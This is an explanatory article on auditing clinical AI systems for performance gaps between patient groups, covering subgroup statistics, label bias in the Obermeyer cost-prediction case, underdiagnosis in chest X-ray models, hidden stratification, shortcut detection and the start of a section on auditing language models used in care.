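The sepsis alert at Tufts detected 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% of those in patients under 34. A subgroup test can reveal such gaps by comparing a system's errors in one group of patients with its errors in the rest. An overall average can easily hide them. If a system detects 90% of cases in most patients but only 60% in a group with a tenth of the cases, its overall sensitivity is still 87%.

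### Choosing the groups and the error

Liu and colleagues take some groups from the characteristics that most studies list in their first table, such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and others from the clinical task and the audit's list of risks. An auditor of a lung nodule detector might separate solid nodules from partly solid ones, which look different on a scan. Software that reads skin photographs should be tested separately on infected lesions, because the steroid creams prescribed for other lesions often make an infection worse. Hospital records seldom label such groups, so someone has to go through the cases and mark them. Reviewing the system's errors can suggest further groups, as it did with the misshapen hips in Adelaide.

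Which error an auditor should compare across patient groups depends on how staff use the system's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, work through three examples. For a sepsis alert or a readmission score, the worst outcome is usually a sick patient who gets no help, so they compare the share of cases missed. Doctors use a predicted risk of death as a number, for instance when discussing with a family how far to take treatment, so the auditor should compare calibration. If the predicted risk is too high for one group, doctors could give up on treating its members too early.

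The auditor then calculates each group's error rates at the threshold the hospital uses. Comparing AUCs is no substitute, and Liu and colleagues reprint results that show why, from a study of retinal screening software. The software checked for eye disease that needs referral in ten sets of patients, including these three.

| Patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Disease missed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
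| Guangdong | 0.949 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 81.6% |
| Mexican | 0.950 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 84.8% |
| Singapore Malay | 0.889 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 73.3% |

The AUCs in the first two rows are nearly equal, yet the software missed six times as much disease in the Mexican patients. It also missed more disease in the Mexican patients than in the Malay patients, for whom its AUC was much lower.

This happens when one group's scores are uniformly lower. Suppose healthy patients' scores centre on 40 and sick patients' scores on 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 50. The system finds 84% of sick patients. In a second group, every score is 5 points lower. Sick patients still outrank healthy ones just as often, so the AUC is 0.92 in both groups, but the system now finds only 69% of sick patients. False alarms also fall, from 16% of healthy patients to 7%.

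### How many patients a test needs

Only patients who have the disease provide information about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many of them in the group:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 138.3$$

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 138 patients from the group who have the disease. If the group makes up 10% of all patients and 5% of its members have the disease, the hospital has to collect data on 138.3/(0.10 × 0.05), or about 27,700 patients.

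Showing that sensitivity differs between two groups takes more patients. Suppose the true sensitivity is 85% in the smaller group and 90% in everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an audit needs about 430 sick patients from the smaller group, which requires testing about 86,000 patients in all.

Auditors can save much of the work of testing a patient group by searching the archive for members who have the disease and running the system on those cases alone. This gives the system's sensitivity but not its positive predictive value, which depends on how common the disease is. Hospitals can also pool their cases, though a gap in performance between patient groups may then reflect differences between the hospitals.

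Liu and colleagues treat a first round of subgroup tests as a way to find groups that may be at risk. They want auditors to confirm any gap with a large enough sample, because the groups are small and there are many of them.

### Many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false finding even if the system treats all of them alike (assuming the tests are independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it also makes the auditor miss many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. With 20 tests, the auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, at most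 about 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

Combining characteristics leaves even fewer patients in each group. One large collection of chest X-rays from Boston groups patients by five age bands, two sexes, six racial or ethnic groups and three kinds of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Native American patients account for 0.29% of the images. In a test set of 36,421 images, that is about 100 images spread over 30 combinations. A system may perform worst on one of these small groups.

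Roy and colleagues examined how an audit performs on small groups. They used simulated patients so that they could build in a disparity and check whether the audit found it. Their KAISEN procedure uses 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases and sorts them by 15 characteristics, including income, insurance and race. For each characteristic it finds the largest gap between any two groups in sensitivity or in the false-positive rate. It then shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

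The most useful part is a calculation of the smallest gap the test could reliably detect:

$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of sick patients in the smallest group. For age, that group had about 30, so the minimum detectable gap is 0.33, or 33 percentage points. The observed gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. An auditor would be wrong to report "no disparity by age", because the test could easily have missed a gap twice as large. Combinations of race and insurance had the largest gap, 70 points, but the smallest combination averaged three sick patients, so its minimum detectable gap is 102 points, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 100.

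The formula is only a rough guide. By its standard, 12 of the 15 characteristics have too few patients to detect the gaps observed, but seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. The significance test also uses healthy patients and the larger groups, which the formula leaves out. The paper's general advice on sample size is also unreliable. According to its text, 8,000 patients per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, but the figure in its table is 73%.

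Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, takes a different approach, using real intensive care records. Adu Bonsu trained two models to predict death in hospital, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a logistic regression, on data from one medical centre. The test combined further patients from that centre with patients from 208 other hospitals. For each of 158 groups, a vulnerability score *V* combines the difference between the two models' AUCs with the group's death rate:

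$$V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS, \qquad D = \frac{|\text{AUC difference}|}{0.30}, \qquad S = 1 - e^{-3 \times \text{death rate}}$$

*V* does not measure bias. If both models fail a group equally badly, *D* is zero. A group in which 30% of patients die has a *V* of 0.15 even when the models' AUCs are identical. That is slightly higher than the *V* of a group with 5% deaths and an AUC difference of 0.10, a difference that Adu Bonsu regards as clinically meaningful.

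None of the 158 groups met the full rule for high priority, which requires both a high score and a clear AUC difference. Among the groups large enough to judge, patients with heart conditions came closest, with a score of 0.19. The rankings were also unstable. The groups' ranking by *V* among the test patients had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by AUC difference in a separate set of about the same size.

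Adu Bonsu also calculated *V* for each of the 145 hospitals with at least 50 test patients. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.39, which Adu Bonsu takes as a reason to repeat the audit at every hospital. Repeating it is sensible, but these scores are weak evidence for doing so. If one patient in ten dies, a hospital with 50 patients has five deaths, and an AUC difference based on five deaths can be large by chance.

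### A programme that used cost to measure need

All these comparisons assume that the reference label means the same thing in every group. The best-known audit in health care found a label whose meaning differed between groups. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. According to Government Technology, the software was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group.

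The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

Unlike most outside auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could measure a gap and also look for its cause. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

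The software predicted cost fairly. Around the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insured people can still struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, and may have good reason to distrust doctors. The more accurately a model predicts such costs, the more it underrates Black patients' needs.

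To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is often quoted, but the simulation used illnesses already on record, while real software has to predict them. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

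| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still picked out people with high costs.

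Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the study on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The researchers continued working with the company without pay to build the change into a later version. The paper does not report that any hospital had received it.

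The company was more defensive in public. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost", and that the score was only one of many things doctors should consider. The model did predict cost well, but the problem was that it predicted cost rather than health needs. The enrolment figures weaken UnitedHealth's second point. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

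Later researchers have returned to the case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests whether the AEquity method can identify the biased label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs such a model should have. When the label is biased, adding an input can improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need, for example if the input mainly records how easily a patient can reach a clinic.

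### The dispute over chest X-rays

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. Using one threshold for everyone, they measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model labelled images with a disease as "no finding". In the Boston collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

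The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both error rates, so the models must be declaring these patients healthy too readily. That is correct, but it doesn't show why the models do this. The invented scores above had the same pattern only because one group's scores were 5 points lower.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between the groups of patients, such as case mix, could produce such gaps. Suppose a model finds 95% of obvious disease and 60% of subtle disease in every group. It finds 81% of cases in a group where 60% of the sick have obvious disease, but 70.5% in a group where only 30% do.

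Prevalence can have a similar effect. Suppose the evidence in an X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by five. The probability of disease then rises to 56% for a patient from a group in which 20% are sick, and to 36% for a patient from a group in which 10% are sick. At a threshold of 50%, a well-calibrated model that can infer the group from the image, as some can, will flag the first patient but not the second. It therefore misses a larger share of the sick patients in the healthier group. No imperfect model can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have equal rates of missed cases and false alarms. The age gap fits this explanation best, since far fewer of the patients under 20 were sick.

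Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so their labels would share any bias in the training labels. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlooked disease more often in Black patients, a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves raised the problem of biased labels.

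In the third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, the models underdiagnosed men and people over 80 the most, which makes a single explanation for the gaps harder to defend. The result for the oldest patients is uncertain because only 37 of their test images had the "no finding" label. This hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, which suggests that which group is underdiagnosed more can depend on how patients come to be in the data.

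In 2023, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reported that part of the disparity disappeared when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The gaps were therefore partly due to who was in each group, and something else accounts for the rest. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maintain that a higher rate of missed disease puts a group at a disadvantage whatever the reason. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the reason. *The medical algorithmic audit*, which Glocker and Seyyed-Kalantari's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi helped write, advises confirming gaps in a larger sample. That would not have settled this argument, because the sample was already huge and a bigger one would have had the same labels.

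The gaps have also appeared in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images together with text. In the Boston collection, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance does not explain the difference, though case mix could.

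In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested several training methods meant to remove such gaps from models for chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. The methods worked on new patients from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer in new settings. A hospital therefore has to repeat the subgroup test on its own patients rather than rely on a developer's evidence that a model is fair.

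### What to do about a gap

When the label is at fault, the developer can change it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and the new model doesn't need race as an input. When the scores for one group are too low, the obvious remedy is a separate threshold for that group. In KAISEN's simulated data, separate thresholds by type of insurance reduced the largest gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from 51 percentage points to 22 on average. Recalibrating the scores for each group reduced the gap in only 19 runs, although it improved calibration in 33. The published results include only the gap, so part of the improvement may have come from worse results in the group that had been doing well.

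Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to separate thresholds. The hospital needs to know each patient's group, and people describe their race differently at different times. A small group has too few cases to set a threshold accurately, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. If the aim is to equalise both missed cases and false alarms, the developer may have to deliberately make the model worse for some patients.

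An auditor can also get the cause wrong. KAISEN includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish a misleading input from unreliable labels. It was right in all 144 simple cases when Roy and colleagues had it examine the right inputs. They also had it examine the wrong inputs in 48 runs where a misleading input was always the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and wrongly identified the labels as the cause in the other 12.

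A hospital that cannot change the model can give the affected group more human review or stop using the system for that group. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusion may "legitimise a two-tier health system", in which the software speeds up care for most patients while the rest wait. This objection is strongest when the group already receives worse care. But continuing to use a system that misses disease more often in one group also creates two-tier care, and the disparity is harder to notice. Exclusion is easiest to defend when the excluded patients get an equally fast reading from a specialist and the developer has a deadline for fixing the problem. Without these conditions, exclusion is hard to justify for any group, especially one defined by race or income.

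### How often anyone reports results by group

Most published studies and device summaries don't contain enough information for such decisions. *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records* (Bozkurt et al., 2020) reviewed 164 studies of models built on health records. Of these, 64% did not report patients' race or ethnicity, let alone results by race. About a quarter omitted sex and a fifth omitted age.

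US device summaries are no better, although FDA guidance quoted by Liu and colleagues says that device labelling should include any differences related to sex, race or ethnicity. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3.6% of the summaries for 692 devices stated the race or ethnicity of the patients tested, and 81.6% did not give their ages. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices, 505 of which had summaries that described a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 28.7% provided data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups. The FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 devices, so those 903 are little more than half of it.

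## Finding failures that no label records

Auditors can test a system by age, race or insurance only if someone has recorded these characteristics. Many failures of image-reading systems depend on things that hospital databases seldom list, such as a tube in the chest or the position of the shoulders. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures do not always match the categories available to developers. Auditors can look for such failures by labelling subtypes of disease by hand, reviewing the system's errors, using software to group cases, or altering the images to see how the output changes.

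### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Hidden stratification occurs when a model performs well on average but poorly on a clinically important subset of cases that the data do not label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes several examples. The most worrying is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air leaks into the space around it. Doctors commonly treat this with a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

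The model learned from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays that uses one label, "pneumothorax", for both untreated and treated collapsed lungs. A radiologist marked which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the researchers scored the model separately on those with and without one.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
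| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

The software could help the patients who don't have a drain. Someone with a drain has already been diagnosed and is in little danger from the collapsed lung, but an untreated collapse can be fatal. Hardly any new cases in an emergency department would have a drain yet, so a hospital using the model to find them should expect an AUC nearer 0.77 than 0.87. Comparing the model's performance by age or sex would probably not have revealed this gap.

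(The three AUCs do not quite fit together. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same X-rays of uncollapsed lungs, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.91. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Untreated lung collapses are often small, and radiologists miss them too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap, so the gap does not prove that the model relies on drains.

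### Listing the subtypes and relabelling

An expert can list the subtypes before the test. Someone then labels every test image with its subtype, and the auditor calculates the accuracy for each. The 2020 paper calls this schema completion and applies it to a public set of limb X-rays that radiologists had marked only as normal or abnormal. The abnormal X-rays included metal implants, fractures and worn joints. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal and 0.76 for worn joints. Poor labels probably contributed to the low AUC for worn joints, because the original radiologists had marked only 60% of them as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures.

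A model can also do badly on a subtype because its training data contained few examples of it. To demonstrate this, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday photographs. The model's accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but its accuracy on sea mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) used an expert list to check a commercial product, Annalise CXR, for the drain problem. Its developers had trained it on labels for 124 findings, including drains. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 X-ray studies. The AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981, and the researchers ruled out a loss of more than 0.05 in patients without a drain. The AUC fell most in patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four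 characteristics tested that was missing from the 124 labels. This pattern fits the idea that detailed labels prevent shortcuts, although a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

This is encouraging, but most of the researchers worked for the company, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. They also compared only AUCs, not sensitivity at the product's threshold.

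A list of possible failures protects patients only against those its author thought of. It also goes out of date as new treatments and devices appear, and labelling thousands of images takes a radiologist a lot of time.

### Reading the errors

No one had planned to check for chest drains until a radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain were unusually common among the missed cases. The relabelling that measured the gap came afterwards.

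An auditor can follow the same steps with any image reader. They compare the errors with a sample of correct answers, write down a suspected pattern, label that feature across the whole test set, and compare error rates with and without it. Labelling the whole set is essential because a feature that is common among the errors may be just as common elsewhere. For example, finding a drain in 80% of missed patients is not evidence of a pattern if 80% of all patients have one. If the error rates do differ, the auditor still needs to confirm the pattern on new images.

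Reading through a model's errors works well for patterns that a person can see, like the misshapen bones in the hip audit. A rare subtype may produce only one or two errors in a test set, and the reader may see nothing that connects them.

### Letting software form the groups

Subgroup discovery automates the search for patterns. Before a neural network gives its score, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. A clustering algorithm can therefore sort the images into groups without subgroup labels, and the auditor checks whether any group has an unusually high error rate.

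Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method called k-means. The algorithm picks a few central points, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its images, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% of the group with few errors. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. The method failed on the limb X-rays because worn joints were about equally common in both groups (12% and 8%).

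*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training teaches a network to ignore image irregularities unrelated to the disease. X-rays with the same subtle flaw may therefore not be close together in the network's internal representation, even if the flaw causes errors.

One way around this is to take the representation from a different model. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the most thorough medical test described here. They used a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records to train a model to detect enlarged hearts, then searched for groups as follows.

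1. CLIP, a general model of images and text, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, which a standard statistical method shortens.
2. The researchers add the heart model's own score for that X-ray.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts 22,263 X-rays into 15 groups with similar numbers and scores. It does not see the reference labels.
4. The researchers assign each of 22,281 new X-rays to the group it fits best and compare the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy in all the others.
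5. To describe a group, they look for recorded characteristics that are unusually common in it.

The discovered groups differed more than groups based on recorded characteristics such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. (The ranges come from the paper's detailed tables and differ slightly from those in its text.)

| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–95% | 61–92% |
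| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUC | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from the rest | 6 | 7 |

The widest gaps may partly reflect how the groups were formed, because the grouping in step 2 used the model's scores. In the most extreme group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, so the model flagged nearly every X-ray. The algorithm could have formed this group just by collecting X-rays with high scores. The group's accuracy of 61% is about what any collection of flagged X-rays would have, since the model's overall results imply a PPV of roughly 60%. Groups with low scores will have low sensitivity for the same reason. AUC is less affected by this problem, and the most extreme group was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest.

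The group with the second-lowest accuracy led to a more useful finding. The researchers kept seeing pacemakers in its images. They retrained the model to do better on this group, without giving it pacemaker labels. Accuracy on images with pacemakers, averaged over patients with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

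Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on failures they had planted. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, each far more often when the heart was enlarged, and trained a new model on these images. The method separated X-rays with only the lines, only the tag, both, and neither. But the marks were designed to be conspicuous, and real flaws may be much fainter.

Some groups had no explanation in the records. Two groups with many tubes and other devices differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and nobody knows why. The groups also changed when the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images. Four of the 15 were then associated with lung disease, compared with none before. Bissoto and colleagues recommend sending patients to a specialist if they belong to a group on which the model performs poorly, even if nobody can explain the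 group. That is reasonable if the model also performs poorly on new patients in the group, but without an explanation the developer has little idea of what to fix.

### When a group is a false lead

When an auditor compares many groups, some look bad by chance. The auditor can guard against this by forming the groups on one set of patients and testing them on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

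People can also misread a group that is real. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 participants groups of images from a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Two discovery algorithms had formed the groups, including one that Bissoto and colleagues later simplified. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model failed, such as stop signs in snow. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them.

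Participants were right more often with the groups the algorithms found than with a random selection of errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and participants often described the same group differently. A radiologist who sees that 18 of 20 X-rays in a group where the model performs poorly show a pacemaker still needs to test the model on other patients with pacemakers.

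### Changing the data or the image

Error rates by group show where a model fails but rarely why. To find out whether a feature affects the output, an auditor has to change that feature and keep everything else the same.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this early on by changing the training data. Their X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two places together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on those from each place separately. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

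A separate network could identify which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To see whether a pneumonia model would use an X-ray's origin to make its predictions, the researchers drew training sets with equal numbers of patients from each place. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how many of the cases came from each place. They tested each model on new X-rays from the same two places and on X-rays from Indiana.

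| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model appeared to perform at the original hospitals. The results from Indiana, the outside site, are imprecise because it had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise at the original hospitals is clear.

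During the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, altered the X-rays themselves. They rebuilt the kind of detector that many groups were publishing. Typically, all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source, such as figures in scientific papers, and all those without it came from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. The rebuilt detectors lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

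The researchers suspected that the predictions depended on the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark left or right, because the style of these letters differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between images with and without COVID-19, and the predicted odds of disease shifted accordingly. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. They also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to lie in the COVID-19 images, and the predicted odds rose.

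Some of the shortcuts also worked in Spain, where the differences in how patients were positioned were similar. Part of the remaining performance may therefore also have come from shortcuts, and an external validation would not distinguish that part from skill.

The models in both studies are now old, and cutting and pasting patches is a crude way to edit an X-ray. Image generators can make more realistic changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray on written request, in under two seconds on a consumer graphics card. A radiologist and a trainee each checked 400 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six diseases the researchers kept, the requested finding appeared 89–99% of the time.

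Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the results. Scores rose for the other diseases as well. In the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass still raised the scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. The researchers conclude that the models use any sign of illness as evidence for every illness.

That is probably true to some extent, but the tool can also mislead. For most diseases, it added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of images, so a model that reports an enlarged heart may be right. A higher hernia score after the tool adds fluid in the lungs is harder to explain this way. The generator may also leave traces that a model can detect but people cannot see. An auditor could check for this by having the generator redraw an X-ray without adding a disease, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random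 patches.

*MedDiME* (2026) uses a generator to remove pacemakers from X-rays, which could show directly whether a model for heart conditions depends on them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that an edited image may reflect the generator's tendencies more than the tested model's, and its method doesn't use a generator.

Edited images can also help repair a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays, and its AUC on outside data improved for five of the six diseases. But each edited image contained only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when a patient had two.

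### What heatmaps can and cannot show

Heatmaps, like the saliency maps in the hip audit, help auditors form suspicions about what affects a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the side markers and shoulders on heatmaps, then edited the images and confirmed that both affected the output.

A heatmap shows where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was. A chest drain lies in the same part of the chest as the air it removes, so a map that highlights this area would look reassuring whether the model had detected the air or the drain. The map also does not establish that the output would change if the highlighted feature were removed.

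Zech and colleagues provide evidence that heatmaps can mislead. Heatmaps of their hospital-recognising network singled out a small metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, but the researchers had scaled the maps to show only the strongest regions. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and examined each one, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions on average. The clues were spread over most of the image, so cropping out the marker would not remove them all. This spread may be due to the hospitals processing or compressing their X-rays differently.

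DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanation tools such as heatmaps should be a prerequisite for using AI in hospitals. Their own study supports a narrower use of heatmaps, to help choose which image edits to test, with the evidence coming from the edits. Most heatmaps also require access to the model's internals, whereas a hospital can submit edited images to any system that accepts them and returns a score.

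### Detecting a shortcut without using it

Zech and colleagues needed their training experiment because a network can recognise a hospital without relying on that information. The distinction matters most for race, sex and age, which networks can often infer from an X-ray. In a common test, researchers keep a disease model's internal representation fixed and train a new final layer to predict, say, the patient's race. If the new layer can do so, the representation contains information about race, but the disease model's own final layer may still ignore it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) found that such a test cannot establish whether a model uses the information, and *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) gives the same warning.

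Deleting the demographic information and repeating the disease test is more informative. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did this with chest X-ray models, removing from their internal representations whatever a simple linear formula could use to predict age, sex or race. The gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank, which suggests that the models had been using information about age, or something closely tied to it. Since many diseases become more common with age, the deletion may also remove genuine signs of disease. A developer who tried this as a remedy would have to check that results had not worsened for any group.

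## Auditing language models used in care

The models in earlier sections return a score or a finding, which an auditor can check against a reference label. This is harder with a language model, which may draft a visit note, comment on a clinician's plan or advise a patient directly, because two very different answers can both be good. Auditors therefore have to define what an error is before they can measure how often the model makes one.

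### What changes when the output is text

A language model's cut-offs are implicit in the model and its prompt, the written instructions that accompany each case, so a hospital can't adjust them by moving a threshold from 93 to 97. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's entries during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the tool gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda solved the problem by rewriting the prompt. An auditor has to test the model and the prompt together, because a change to either can change the advice.

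The answer can also differ when someone submits the same case twice, since language models generate text partly at random. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to a case, an auditor needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) sent each message three times and got nearly the same urgency ratings, but they had set the randomness low and asked for one of four fixed categories.

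Models can also become unavailable before an audit is finished. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected their main results in March 2026. When they tried to fill the gaps in August, they could not repeat six queries because the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

Finally, the reference label is often an opinion. No scan or biopsy can show whether a depressed patient should have seen a doctor within a day or within a week. In the psychiatric study, fifty clinicians rated the 112 cases on four levels of urgency, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

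### Grading answers against written criteria

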